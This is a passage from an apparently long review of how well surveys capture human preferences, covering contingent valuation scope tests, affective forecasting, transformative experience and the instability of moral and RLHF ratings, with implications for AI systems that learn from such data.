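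In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman and Ritov, 1994), people read headline-like statements about public problems. Some stated what they would contribute, while others rated their opinion of the proposed remedy or the personal satisfaction of contributing. *Economic preferences or attitude expressions* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) later described such dollar answers as expressions of attitude. On this account, a person who reads about dying birds forms a feeling, probably from a mental picture of a few oily birds, then looks for a sum that matches it. A hundred times as many birds would produce much the same picture, and so a similar sum.

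This would explain why dollar answers agree closely with other ratings of how attractive or upsetting something is. It would also explain why they vary more from person to person, since people have no common rule for turning a feeling into dollars. It implies that researchers can learn from the answers which causes people care about, but little about how much the size of a program matters to them. An AI could learn from such a survey that people would rather help birds than repaint bridges, but not how many birds they would value as much as a repainted bridge.

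### The scope test

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for claims after oil spills, asked an expert panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics whether the method was reliable enough. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) called embedding perhaps the most important internal argument against the surveys. An earlier study by Kahneman had found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. The panel thought diminishing value could explain some flattening in what people would pay, but not why they would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing extra for more.

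The panel treated internal consistency as a minimum requirement because there was no way to check the survey answers against the right ones. A company that surveys demand for a new product can later compare its forecast with sales, but no similar check exists for how much people value a species they will never see.

The panel therefore put the burden of proof on survey designers and said it would judge findings unreliable if they did not respond adequately to the scope of the harm. Researchers turned this into the scope test, in which they ask separate groups about different sizes of the same good and check whether the group with the larger good offers more. The panel rejected asking one person about several sizes, because that person will notice the pattern and offer more for the larger ones to be consistent.

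The panel also advised interviewers to put the question as a referendum, remind people what else they could spend the money on, allow them to give no answer, and ask why they voted as they did. It had particular doubts about whether people accept what a survey tells them. People who read that a river will recover in two years, but assume officials always play down such damage, will price a worse spill than the one described.

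It concluded that good contingent valuation studies could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" of a court's assessment of damages.

### Whether passing is enough

Supporters of the method say the bird study is not representative. In an earlier paper, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson argues that scope insensitivity is not typical of the field. Whitehead (2013), summarizing a reply to critics that he co-wrote, says studies tend to pass a scope test. Carson adds that seemingly irrational results often match economic theory. For example, a good should be worth less when it comes late in a list, after people have spent money on other things. Politicians seem to know this, since they fight over the order of an agenda. Markets show many of the same oddities, and few people conclude from this that consumers have no preferences.

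Two facts weaken the evidence from the pass rate. First, Boyle wrote that the bird study led researchers to design their surveys more carefully so that they would be more likely to show sensitivity to scope. Better descriptions may have helped people understand how large the good was, or survey writers may have learned how to make size stand out. A pass could result from either, but the two have very different implications for whether the answers reflect what people value. Second, Boyle said that identifying sensitivity to scope remained difficult two decades later.

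The other weakness is that a survey passes the test if the difference between groups is statistically significant, so with enough respondents e = 0.02 would pass. The panel wrote "inadequate", which left researchers to argue about how much responsiveness is enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train proposed criteria for adequacy in 2012, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) criticized them in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. Whitehead (2016) also considered how large a response would be plausible, in *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*. Researchers have not agreed on a minimum for e, and it's hard to see how they could, because the right value depends on how fast each person's concern diminishes.

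### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Diamond and Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation*, a 1994 article, proposed a stricter check that avoids this difficulty. The adding-up test requires that:

payment for X + payment for Y once X is in place = payment for X and Y together

Suppose one group would pay $30 to clean a lake. A second group, told that the first lake is already clean, would pay $20 to clean another. A third group, asked about cleaning both lakes, should offer about $50. If it offers $32, the survey can still pass a scope test because $32 is more than $30, even though the offer is $18 too low.

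The test already allows for diminishing value, so that can't explain this result. The second lake may be worth much less than the first, and the researcher measures this by asking the second group to value it with the first lake already in place. In strict theory the second group should also be $30 poorer, but $30 makes little difference to most household budgets. Diamond and Hausman wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed the test.

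Almost two decades later, in the same journal issue as Carson's article, Hausman (2012) concluded in *Contingent Valuation* that the surveys had not improved and should have "zero weight" in public decisions until their long-standing problems were solved. According to an OECD summary, he found three such problems: people overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, respond too little to the scope of what is offered, and demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He believed that respondents invent their answers during the interview, and he preferred to leave such values to experts. *From Hopeless to Curious* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) disputed his selection of studies but claimed only that the debate was still open.

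Overstatement is the least serious problem with these surveys. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35%. If people overstated every value by 35%, a researcher could correct the results by dividing by 1.35. No such correction works when stated payments change too little with the quantity of the good, because the researcher would need to know how much people care about quantity, which is what the survey was meant to measure.

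Supporters have mostly answered the adding-up test by questioning its authority. According to Whitehead's summary of the 2013 reply, there is little support for treating the test as definitive. Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran an adding-up test in 2015, Whitehead criticized it, and they answered in 2020 with a list of mistakes they said he had made. Whitehead (2024) admits one, says correcting it does not change his conclusions, and defends the other eleven as mostly standard practice. After thirty years, the two sides still disagree about which results count as a failure.

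Supporters argue that the test is hard on respondents. A person has to imagine that the first lake is already clean and may not manage it, just as people may not believe that a river will recover in two years. Failing the test would then show that people ignored part of the description, not that they have no values about lakes. This defense is reasonable for surveys about lakes but much weaker for surveys about unprecedented futures, where everything people know about the good comes from the description.

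### Futures with a million times more lives

The bird study varied the size of the good by a factor of 100, but the number of people who ever live could differ by factors of millions between possible futures. Suppose an AI asks people to value a future with 10 billion lives and another with a million times as many. If e = 0.2, they will value the larger future about 16 times as highly. If e = 0.04, as in the linear bird model, they will value it less than twice as highly.

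Suppose the AI has to choose between a plan that guarantees the smaller future and a plan with a 5% chance of the larger one and a 95% chance of nothing. If the smaller future has a value of 1, then with e = 0.2 the gamble is worth 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so the AI should take the guarantee. With e = 0.25, the larger future has a value of about 32, so the gamble is worth 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 and the AI should take it. The decision changes at an elasticity of about 0.22. The gap between 0.2 and 0.25 is as large as the gap between the linear and log models of the bird study, which used the same answers from the same people, so the choice of statistical method could determine which future the AI pursues. These calculations also assume that e stays constant over a range that no survey has tested.

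A low elasticity may also reflect what someone believes. Some people think that more lives do not make a good future better, and they would give equal answers even after careful thought. Others would give equal answers because "billions" and "millions of billions" both register as "a lot". Surveys about human extinction have the same ambiguity, and comparing answers from separate groups cannot resolve it.

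Showing one person both futures would help. Someone who still gives equal answers, and can defend them, has probably expressed a view about population, while someone who changes their answer had probably not taken in the size. But the panel's objection to this design still applies, and orderly answers can start from an arbitrary value, as the scream experiment showed. Most people might say that the larger future is better. The AI would then have some reason to trust that ranking, but much less reason to trust "twice as good" or "a thousand times as good". The panel noted something similar in market research, where surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. Methods that build up a value through a series of easier questions may reduce the problem.

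An AI could also avoid asking about size by asking what one good life is worth and multiplying by the number of lives. The panel similarly wanted people to value a single year of damage and leave experts to add up the years. This method would remove scope insensitivity from the answers, but it would also commit the AI to the view that a million times more lives are a million times better. Many people reject that view, and the survey's respondents would have had no chance to judge it.

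## Predicted feelings compared with experienced ones

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. These forecasts are easier to check than answers to valuation surveys, because the event often happens and researchers can then ask people how they feel. Disputes over valuation surveys persist partly because there is no known true value of, for example, 200,000 birds to compare the answers with. Affective forecasts also influence preferences. Someone asked whether they want to live among copied minds will probably try to imagine what it would be like, and if people's imagination errs in a consistent direction, their preferences will too.

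Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, split a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. Most of the research concerns strength and duration.

### Waiting for the event

The cleanest test has the same people predict how they will feel about an event and report how they feel once it has happened. A quicker test compares predictions from people who have not been through the event with reports from people who have, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

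*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared predicted and experienced happiness after tenure decisions. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be, in general, in the years after getting or being refused tenure (a permanent post). Former assistant professors whose cases the university had decided in the previous ten years reported how happy they were. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 7.

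| Time since the decision | Outcome | Average predicted happiness | Average reported happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Up to 5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| 6 to 10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| 6 to 10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years. Among people who had already received a decision, the difference was about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. The predictions for later years were about right. But the reports of recent refusals come from only seven people, and those people may have cared less to begin with, because the academics who most dreaded refusal may have worked hardest to avoid it.

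Gilbert and colleagues raised this second problem themselves, so they followed one group of voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, predicted that a month after a defeat their happiness would average 4.07. It actually averaged 5.33, slightly higher than before the vote. Bush's supporters predicted their happiness fairly well. The researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters, though, and a lost election is a small misfortune for most people.

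Students who had never been through a breakup also expected the pain to last longer than it seemed to last for those who had, while single students accurately predicted how happy they would be in a relationship. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, they found a substantial overestimate for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and almost none for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). If the same holds for whole societies, people overestimate how unhappy a feared future would make them more than they overestimate how happy a hoped-for one would. An AI that ranked futures by these forecasts would then put too much weight on avoiding the feared ones.

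### Imagining dialysis

The errors can be larger with serious illness. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 49 patients who needed a machine to filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and at each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so the ratings didn't rely on their memory of the week.

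The dialysis patients' moods averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, most of them for a year or more, they predicted an average of −0.38. *Affective forecasting*, the Happier Lives Institute's review of this research, says people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. The healthy people in this study did not, since on average they predicted a negative mood and the patients' average was positive.

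The patients made a similar mistake, overestimating how good their moods would have been if they had never been ill. They put the average at 1.16, well above what the healthy people recorded, and did not realize how far they had adapted to their illness.

A patient's "very pleasant" may not mean the same as a healthy person's. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are they really that happy?*, tested for this difference in patients with chronic illnesses and concluded that it did not explain their high ratings. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to take part, but those who declined rated their mood similarly on a short questionnaire.

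Riis and colleagues point out that people value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. A healthy person who dreads dialysis may be thinking of the career or the travel they would lose, and dialysis patients' cheerful average mood does not show that this dread is mistaken. Economists separate decision utility, the value people's choices imply, from experience utility, how the outcome feels to them. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) considers the place of both in public policy. An AI that counted only experience utility, and corrected every forecast for adaptation, could justify forcing almost any change on people as long as they would get used to it.

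### Where the forecasts go wrong

Part of the error comes from what people pay attention to when they predict their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after their team wins an important game. The fans think about the game and forget the work deadlines and other things that will be on their minds that week. Psychologists call this focalism, or the focusing illusion.

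Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to 5, and others rated the likely satisfaction of a student like themselves at another of the universities. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but Midwesterners expected a student like them to be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians put the difference at 0.64. Californians did like their winters much better, by about 4 points, as both groups expected, but both overestimated how much winters matter to how people rate their lives. Schkade and Kahneman concluded, "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think."

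They had started by asking how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on later generations, and they suspected that people would exaggerate how much global warming harms happiness. The Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American power industry, paid for the study, so this extrapolation deserves some suspicion. The difference between a mild winter and a cold one is weak evidence about the effects of failed harvests or flooded cities. The basic point about attention is still plausible, and a survey about copied minds would have the same problem. The question makes people think about copying, and they are likely to leave out the meals, commutes and family quarrels that would still fill most days.

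People also underestimate how well they cope. Gilbert and colleagues call the ways people explain away disappointments the "psychological immune system", and the failure to allow for them "immune neglect". In one experiment, students learned that either a computer program, whose judgment is easy to dismiss, or a team of skilled clinicians had classified them as the worst of three personality types. Other students only predicted how they would feel. Across the laboratory experiments, people's predictions were too gloomy and took no account of whether the bad news would be easy to explain away.

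People may adapt less well to a change they expect to be reversed. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily hopeless*, followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose colostomy was permanent adapted to it, while those who could expect to have it reversed did not. People in a reversible trial of a new kind of society might likewise never adapt to it as they would to a permanent one, which would limit what we could learn from the trial.

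People also wrongly project their present tastes and opinions onto their future selves, as hungry shoppers do when they buy too much food for later in the week. Richards's supporters among the Texas voters did something similar. They rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a prospective governor and expected to give him the same rating if he won, but a month after he won they gave him 3.60. They had not foreseen this change, and his actions as governor could not have caused it because he had not yet taken office.

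People sometimes mispredict their feelings because they imagine the wrong event. Gilbert and colleagues note that "going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly to a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire, and that people who imagine one version often forget the others. "A world of copied minds" covers far more versions, and the respondent will probably picture one of them, perhaps from a film.

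### The argument about the question

All of these studies judge people's predictions against their later reports, but those reports also depend on how people are asked. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the two answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second.

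Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual procedure creates part of the error it measures. Researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as winning an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general". Having just imagined the event, people may reasonably take this to mean how happy they will be about it. Weeks later the researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event, so people answer a different question from the one they had in mind when they made the prediction.

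To test this, Levine and colleagues had 394 students predict their reactions to the 2008 US presidential election. The predictions were the same whether the question asked about happiness in general or about the result. When students later reported their general happiness, they had predicted much stronger feelings than they reported, and the correlation between prediction and report was 0.30. When they reported their happiness about Barack Obama's victory, the correlation was 0.89 and the overestimate disappeared. In another group, at least three-quarters of those who answered the general question said they had understood it as a question about the election. In a study of exam grades by Levine and colleagues, adding two questions that made the meaning clear reduced the error among students who got a worse grade than they expected from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale.

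Gilbert and colleagues had considered a similar objection in 1998. They replied that people who forget that they won't always be thinking about an event have made a real mistake about the future. That's right if people understood the question, but Levine found evidence that many didn't. Still, the students with disappointing grades overestimated even after the clarification, so the wording seems to explain much of the error but not all of it.

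Wilson and Gilbert's *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) mainly criticizes Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of 84 studies. Wilson and Gilbert said that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, used a faulty classification, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some of the studies it included. Levine and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they recoded the studies as Wilson and Gilbert recommended.

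Later evidence mostly supports a distinction between feelings about an event and feelings in general. Dore et al. (2016) used a ten-year study of Americans' memories and emotions after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and found that people predicted quite accurately how they would feel about the attacks years later. But they were predicting feelings they had already begun to have. Someone who says they would hate living among copied minds may be right about how they would feel whenever the subject came up, but they are probably a worse judge of how often it would come up, and so of how their life there would go.

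A survey can reduce this error. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which college football fans overestimated their feelings less after listing how they would spend their time in the days after a game. An AI could ask people to describe an ordinary week in a proposed world before asking whether they would want to live there. But this requires some idea of what an ordinary week would contain, and for many unprecedented futures the AI would have to make that up.

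### Asking someone who has been there

People can often use others' reports instead of imagining how an event will feel. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and three colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group made better predictions. An experiment on reactions to a peer's evaluation gave the same result. In both experiments, people wrongly believed that information about the event itself would help more.

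The stranger's rating works because it reflects the whole experience, including whatever the forecaster would have left out or misjudged. Schkade and Kahneman found a related pattern when they asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated that people with paraplegia were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% for bad moods and 53% for good ones.

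None of this is available for a world that nobody has lived in. Identical twins may have the closest experience to living in a world of copied minds, but sharing a face and a birthday doesn't teach them what it is like to share memories and a claim to the same house. Asking thousands more people, or having a language model predict their answers, would only add more imagined reactions.

### Experiences that change the judge

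The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that for some choices the trouble goes deeper than poor forecasting. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally in the standard sense, a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. When the choice is about how to live, the value of an outcome depends heavily on what it would be like for that person to live it.
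3. There are experiences that people can understand only by having them. Someone who has never tasted a durian cannot work out the taste from a description.
4. So before such an experience, a person cannot give it a value, and cannot choose it or refuse it rationally in the standard sense.

Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about, and Paul calls a choice transformative when it involves both kinds of change. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. If you join them, you will probably agree. But becoming a vampire would produce that approval, so it isn't obvious that it should settle your choice now.

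Critics have objected to step 2 because people choose for many reasons besides what a life would be like. Someone may refuse to become a vampire because vampires drink blood, without needing to know what drinking it is like.

Step 4 also may not follow from step 3, because people can know something about an experience's value without knowing exactly what it is like. A couple who read that most parents are glad they had children, and that some are not, can put rough probabilities on both outcomes. Paul replies that such figures describe other people, and that choosing by them means no longer deciding by what the life would be like for you. That seems a small loss when the evidence is good. In the dialysis study, patients' reports were a much better guide than healthy people's imaginations. Testimony is less helpful with the change in values, because the people giving it judge the new life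 by standards it may have given them.

Richard Pettigrew takes up the change in values in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In his view, a person deciding what to do should combine the values of their present self with those of the past and future selves they have had or might have. Suppose someone now rates copying their mind at 2 and staying single at 6. They think there is a 70% chance that, after copying, they would rate it at 9, and a 30% chance that they would rate it at 1, so the expected later rating is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. If they stay single, they expect to go on rating that at 6. Leaving past selves aside, and giving the later self a weight of w:

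value of copying = (1 − w) × 2 + w × 6.6 = 2 + 4.6w

value of staying single = 6

Copying is the better choice only if w is above about 0.87, so someone who weighted the two selves equally would stay single, while someone who cared only about the later self would make the copy. The method makes the choice manageable, but the result depends on a weight that the calculation can't provide. It also assumes that a 9 from the later self means as much as a 9 from the present one, the kind of assumption that Lacey and colleagues had to test with patients.

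Paul suggests choosing by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. That describes some decisions well, such as moving abroad at twenty. But people refuse many discoveries, including heroin addiction, because they have a fair idea that the result would be bad. They must therefore be able to value some experiences they have not had, at least roughly.

### From one person to a whole society

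Paul's argument concerns one person deciding about their own life. A society is better placed in some ways. Many questions about copied minds do not depend on what copying feels like, such as whether a copy should inherit half a house or whether a company should be free to run a thousand copies of one employee. A society can also let volunteers go first and learn from their reports. These volunteers would be people who liked the idea, however, so their reports would have the same weakness as the tenure study, in which the people who lived through an outcome may have differed from those who feared it.

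In other ways a society's position is worse than an individual's. A person who becomes a vampire out of curiosity takes the risk mostly for themselves, but a government that permits copying for the sake of discovery imposes risk on people who would rather not find out, including children who have no say.

Pettigrew's method also becomes harder to apply when some of the later judges are new people and the choice affects how many of them there are. If a billion copies are created and are glad to exist, counting their approval in full would make almost any plan that creates enough contented copies look right. Counting only the people alive now would leave the decision to people forecasting a life none of them has seen. Asking what people would want after living both ways, a form of idealised preference, doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because living both ways would already have changed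 them. An AI that asked people about such a plan would have to decide whose answers counted before it collected any.

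## Putting the same question to the same person again

An AI cannot directly observe what people want, but it can ask them the same question twice, some time apart, and compare the answers. Researchers call this a test-retest check, and it measures reliability without requiring a known right answer. If the answers differ, the person may have changed their mind, the question may have poorly measured a view that stayed the same, or the person may have had no view at all. Political scientists have argued about how to tell these cases apart since the 1960s, when an analysis of American voters suggested that many of them were guessing.

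### Voters who seemed to guess

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a national survey that put the same policy questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, reports correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 between people's answers two years apart.

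In 1964 Converse argued that few of these people had really changed their minds. The national totals hardly moved, so nearly every switch in one direction would have needed a matching switch in the other. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should add up over time. He proposed that some people held a firm view and never changed it, while everyone else had a non-attitude and answered at random. If a share s of people hold firm views and the rest flip coins on a two-sided question, the share who give the same answer twice is:

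s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal thirteen in twenty, s must be 0.3, so 70% of the public would have no view.

Converse tested the idea by separating people who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 from those who did not. If only guessers switch, the switchers' 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The others should be a mix of firm believers and guessers who happened to give the same answer twice. The results matched these predictions almost perfectly on a question about power and housing, and came close on the other questions.

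Other researchers blamed the questions. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same data in 1975 and concluded, in a line that Smith quotes, "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". On this reading, nearly everyone has a stable position, but vague questions make it hard to measure. For example, one question lumped power stations and housing together, so a voter who wanted public power stations and private housing might have leaned one way in 1956 and the other in 1958.

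Converse replied that the same team's questions on other subjects got steady answers, and that political elites gave more coherent answers than the public. Smith thinks the comparison with elites is weak, because the American elites had often answered notably different questions, and only once.

The two readings predict different patterns, but researchers have to ask the same people many times to see the difference. Suppose everyone has a firm view on a two-sided question and reports it correctly with probability p. The share who give the same answer twice is then p² + (1 − p)², which is about 65% when p is 0.77. The table compares this with Converse's model.

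| Times asked | Same answer every time, if 30% have a firm view and 70% guess | Same answer every time, if everyone has a view and reports it correctly 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 8% |

The predictions are identical after three surveys, so on a yes-or-no question Converse's close fit would have been no evidence against Achen. The predictions differ widely after ten surveys. The second column of predictions assumes that everybody errs equally often, which is unlikely, but Converse's division of people into firm believers and pure guessers is just as crude. Robert Erikson reanalyzed the survey in 1979 and rejected a literal reading of Converse's model.

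Some people do give opinions they don't have. In a 1978 survey that Smith describes, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood between conservative and liberal when the interviewer didn't offer that answer, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer did. In a study in an Illinois community, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on the issue anyway.

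Smith also points out that Converse's idea of a non-attitude is vague. It seems to include someone who has never thought about an issue but understands the question and gives an answer that honestly reflects their reaction. That person is constructing a preference, and most people asked about copied minds for the first time would be doing the same. If they build their answer from the same values each time, they might well give the same one a month later, whereas a guesser would repeat an answer only by luck.

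### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some people also change their moral judgments when asked again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others, as in the trolley problem.

Boerstler and colleagues tested the kind of choices researchers use to teach an AI people's moral views. They recruited people online, described two fictional patients who both needed a kidney, and asked which should get the only one available. In one hard case, Patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The descriptions also covered weight and expected working hours.

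People made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, three of them easy and three designed to divide opinion. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of their details to make the repeated cases harder to recognize.

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who chooses the same patient in eight sessions out of ten has a response stability of 80%. With two options, the minimum is 50%, but someone who chose by coin flip in ten sessions would average about 62%, because one answer usually comes up more often.

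In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, response stability was at least 99% on the easy cases and between 86% and 88% on the contested ones. In the smaller study, with 19 people, it was 90% to 95% on the cases meant to be contested. Someone with a response stability of 86% will still contradict themselves about a quarter of the time when asked the same question twice, since 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24.

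The larger study showed each repeated case up to twenty times, which was enough to compare the two explanations of inconsistency, but neither fits in its pure form. On each contested case, between 15 and 23 people chose the same patient every time. If everybody had the same 14% chance of departing from their real view, only about one person in twenty would give the same answer all twenty times. Another 20 to 25 people gave their usual answer between 80% and 99% of the time, which people choosing at random would rarely do. Only three or four split their answers almost evenly. Most people therefore seem to have had a real leaning, strong in some and weak in others. This doesn't settle the older dispute, though, because they judged patients over two weeks, while Converse's voters judged government policy over four years.

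Weak preferences explain part of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers. The number of details that differed mattered less, since answers to one easy case were 99% stable even though the patients differed on all five. Haste was not the cause, since in one contested case people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. Few of the changed answers can have been accidental, because people were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

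The researchers also checked whether each person's general approach stayed the same across sessions. They fitted a statistical model to a person's choices in each session and used it to predict that person's choice in every possible pair of patients. Predictions from different sessions with the same person matched about 80% of the time. Predictions for different people matched about 74% of the time, so people were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with strangers.

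Some of that disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices. When Boerstler and colleagues applied the procedure to an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule, the models still agreed only 88% to 89% of the time.

### A larger test and its effect on prediction

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with far more people. The results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who kept coming back were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the public's preferences may be less stable than these results suggest.

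Each session again had 60 comparisons, including six cases that each appeared twice. The patients now differed on up to eight details, including children, past violent crimes and drinking. In the two simplest repeated cases, one detail favored one patient and the other seven favored the other. Two harder cases had two details on each side and the rest equal, and the two with the most trade-offs had four on each side. On average, people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and much less often on the two simplest. People who used more of the details changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to decide.

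Keswani and colleagues define model stability as the agreement between the models from two of a person's sessions, corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons, and chance would produce 50%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Neither guessing nor a question that stayed equally bad would produce a decline, so it suggests that some people changed how they decided, although tiredness could also produce it.

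The researchers divided people at the median on each measure. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable, with about 50 in each mixed group. The researchers trained models on part of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For GPT-2, an older language model trained on answers pooled from everyone, the gap was 5 points, but its predictions were worse for every group.

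Some of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer only 80% of the time, even a perfect account of their views will predict only 80% of their answers. But predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse for sessions further from the one used for training, as would happen if their views were shifting.

The stable group relied on fewer details from the start, and on fewer still as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tiring and saving effort, in which case an AI should arguably ignore the change. Or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Their choices could look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that an AI also needs to learn people's reasons. That would help only if the reasons people give are their real ones, and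 choice blindness studies show that people can sincerely explain choices they never made.

These studies have limits for anyone interested in long-range plans. They lasted days or weeks, and the participants were not doctors or patients and had nothing at stake. The questions were at least easy to understand, since everybody knows roughly what it means to die or have children.

### Ratings that train AI

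Developers rarely ask people to rate the same chatbot reply twice, so RLHF data seldom allows this kind of check. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose 44 re-rated items came up earlier, looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. By the 15-point standard described earlier, ratings were inconsistent for 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

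Both figures depend heavily on what counts as very similar. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that estimates how close two texts are in meaning, and set a lower similarity threshold for PluriHarms because nobody there rated an identical request twice. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of requests. In four of the seven, the researchers judged one request worse than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. They judged the other three pairs equivalent, and there 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that differed mainly in wording.

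The PRISM figure has a different problem. When the researchers required the replies to be identical as well as the requests, the 136 inconsistent pairs fell to 65, so in more than half of the original pairs people may simply have liked one reply more than the other. Requiring both replies to come from the same chatbot left 44. An appendix to the paper gives an inconsistency rate of 55% for the same dataset and threshold, based on almost 44,000 pairs instead of 683. The rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

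Ghafouri and colleagues also classified each of the 44 cases by the kind of inconsistency it showed. They counted a case as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no preference that might explain the ratings. That rule made it almost inevitable that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would fall into that category. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same to an observer.

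Their most worrying result is that dropping the people whose scores varied a lot flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. This came from a simulation with panels of five raters, a realistic number for this kind of work. To measure variation, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much random sets of that person's scores varied.

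However, this measure compares one person's scores for different requests on the same theme, not their repeated answers to the same request. Someone who thinks some privacy questions are innocent and others dangerous will therefore look less consistent than someone who scores them all at 70. Keeping only the more consistent people flipped the verdicts on 17 requests, but keeping only the less consistent people also flipped 11, so part of the effect may come from changing who is on the panel.

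The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable ratings make verdicts more lenient. The difference could also mean that people who see a whole theme as dangerous give scores that are both high and similar.

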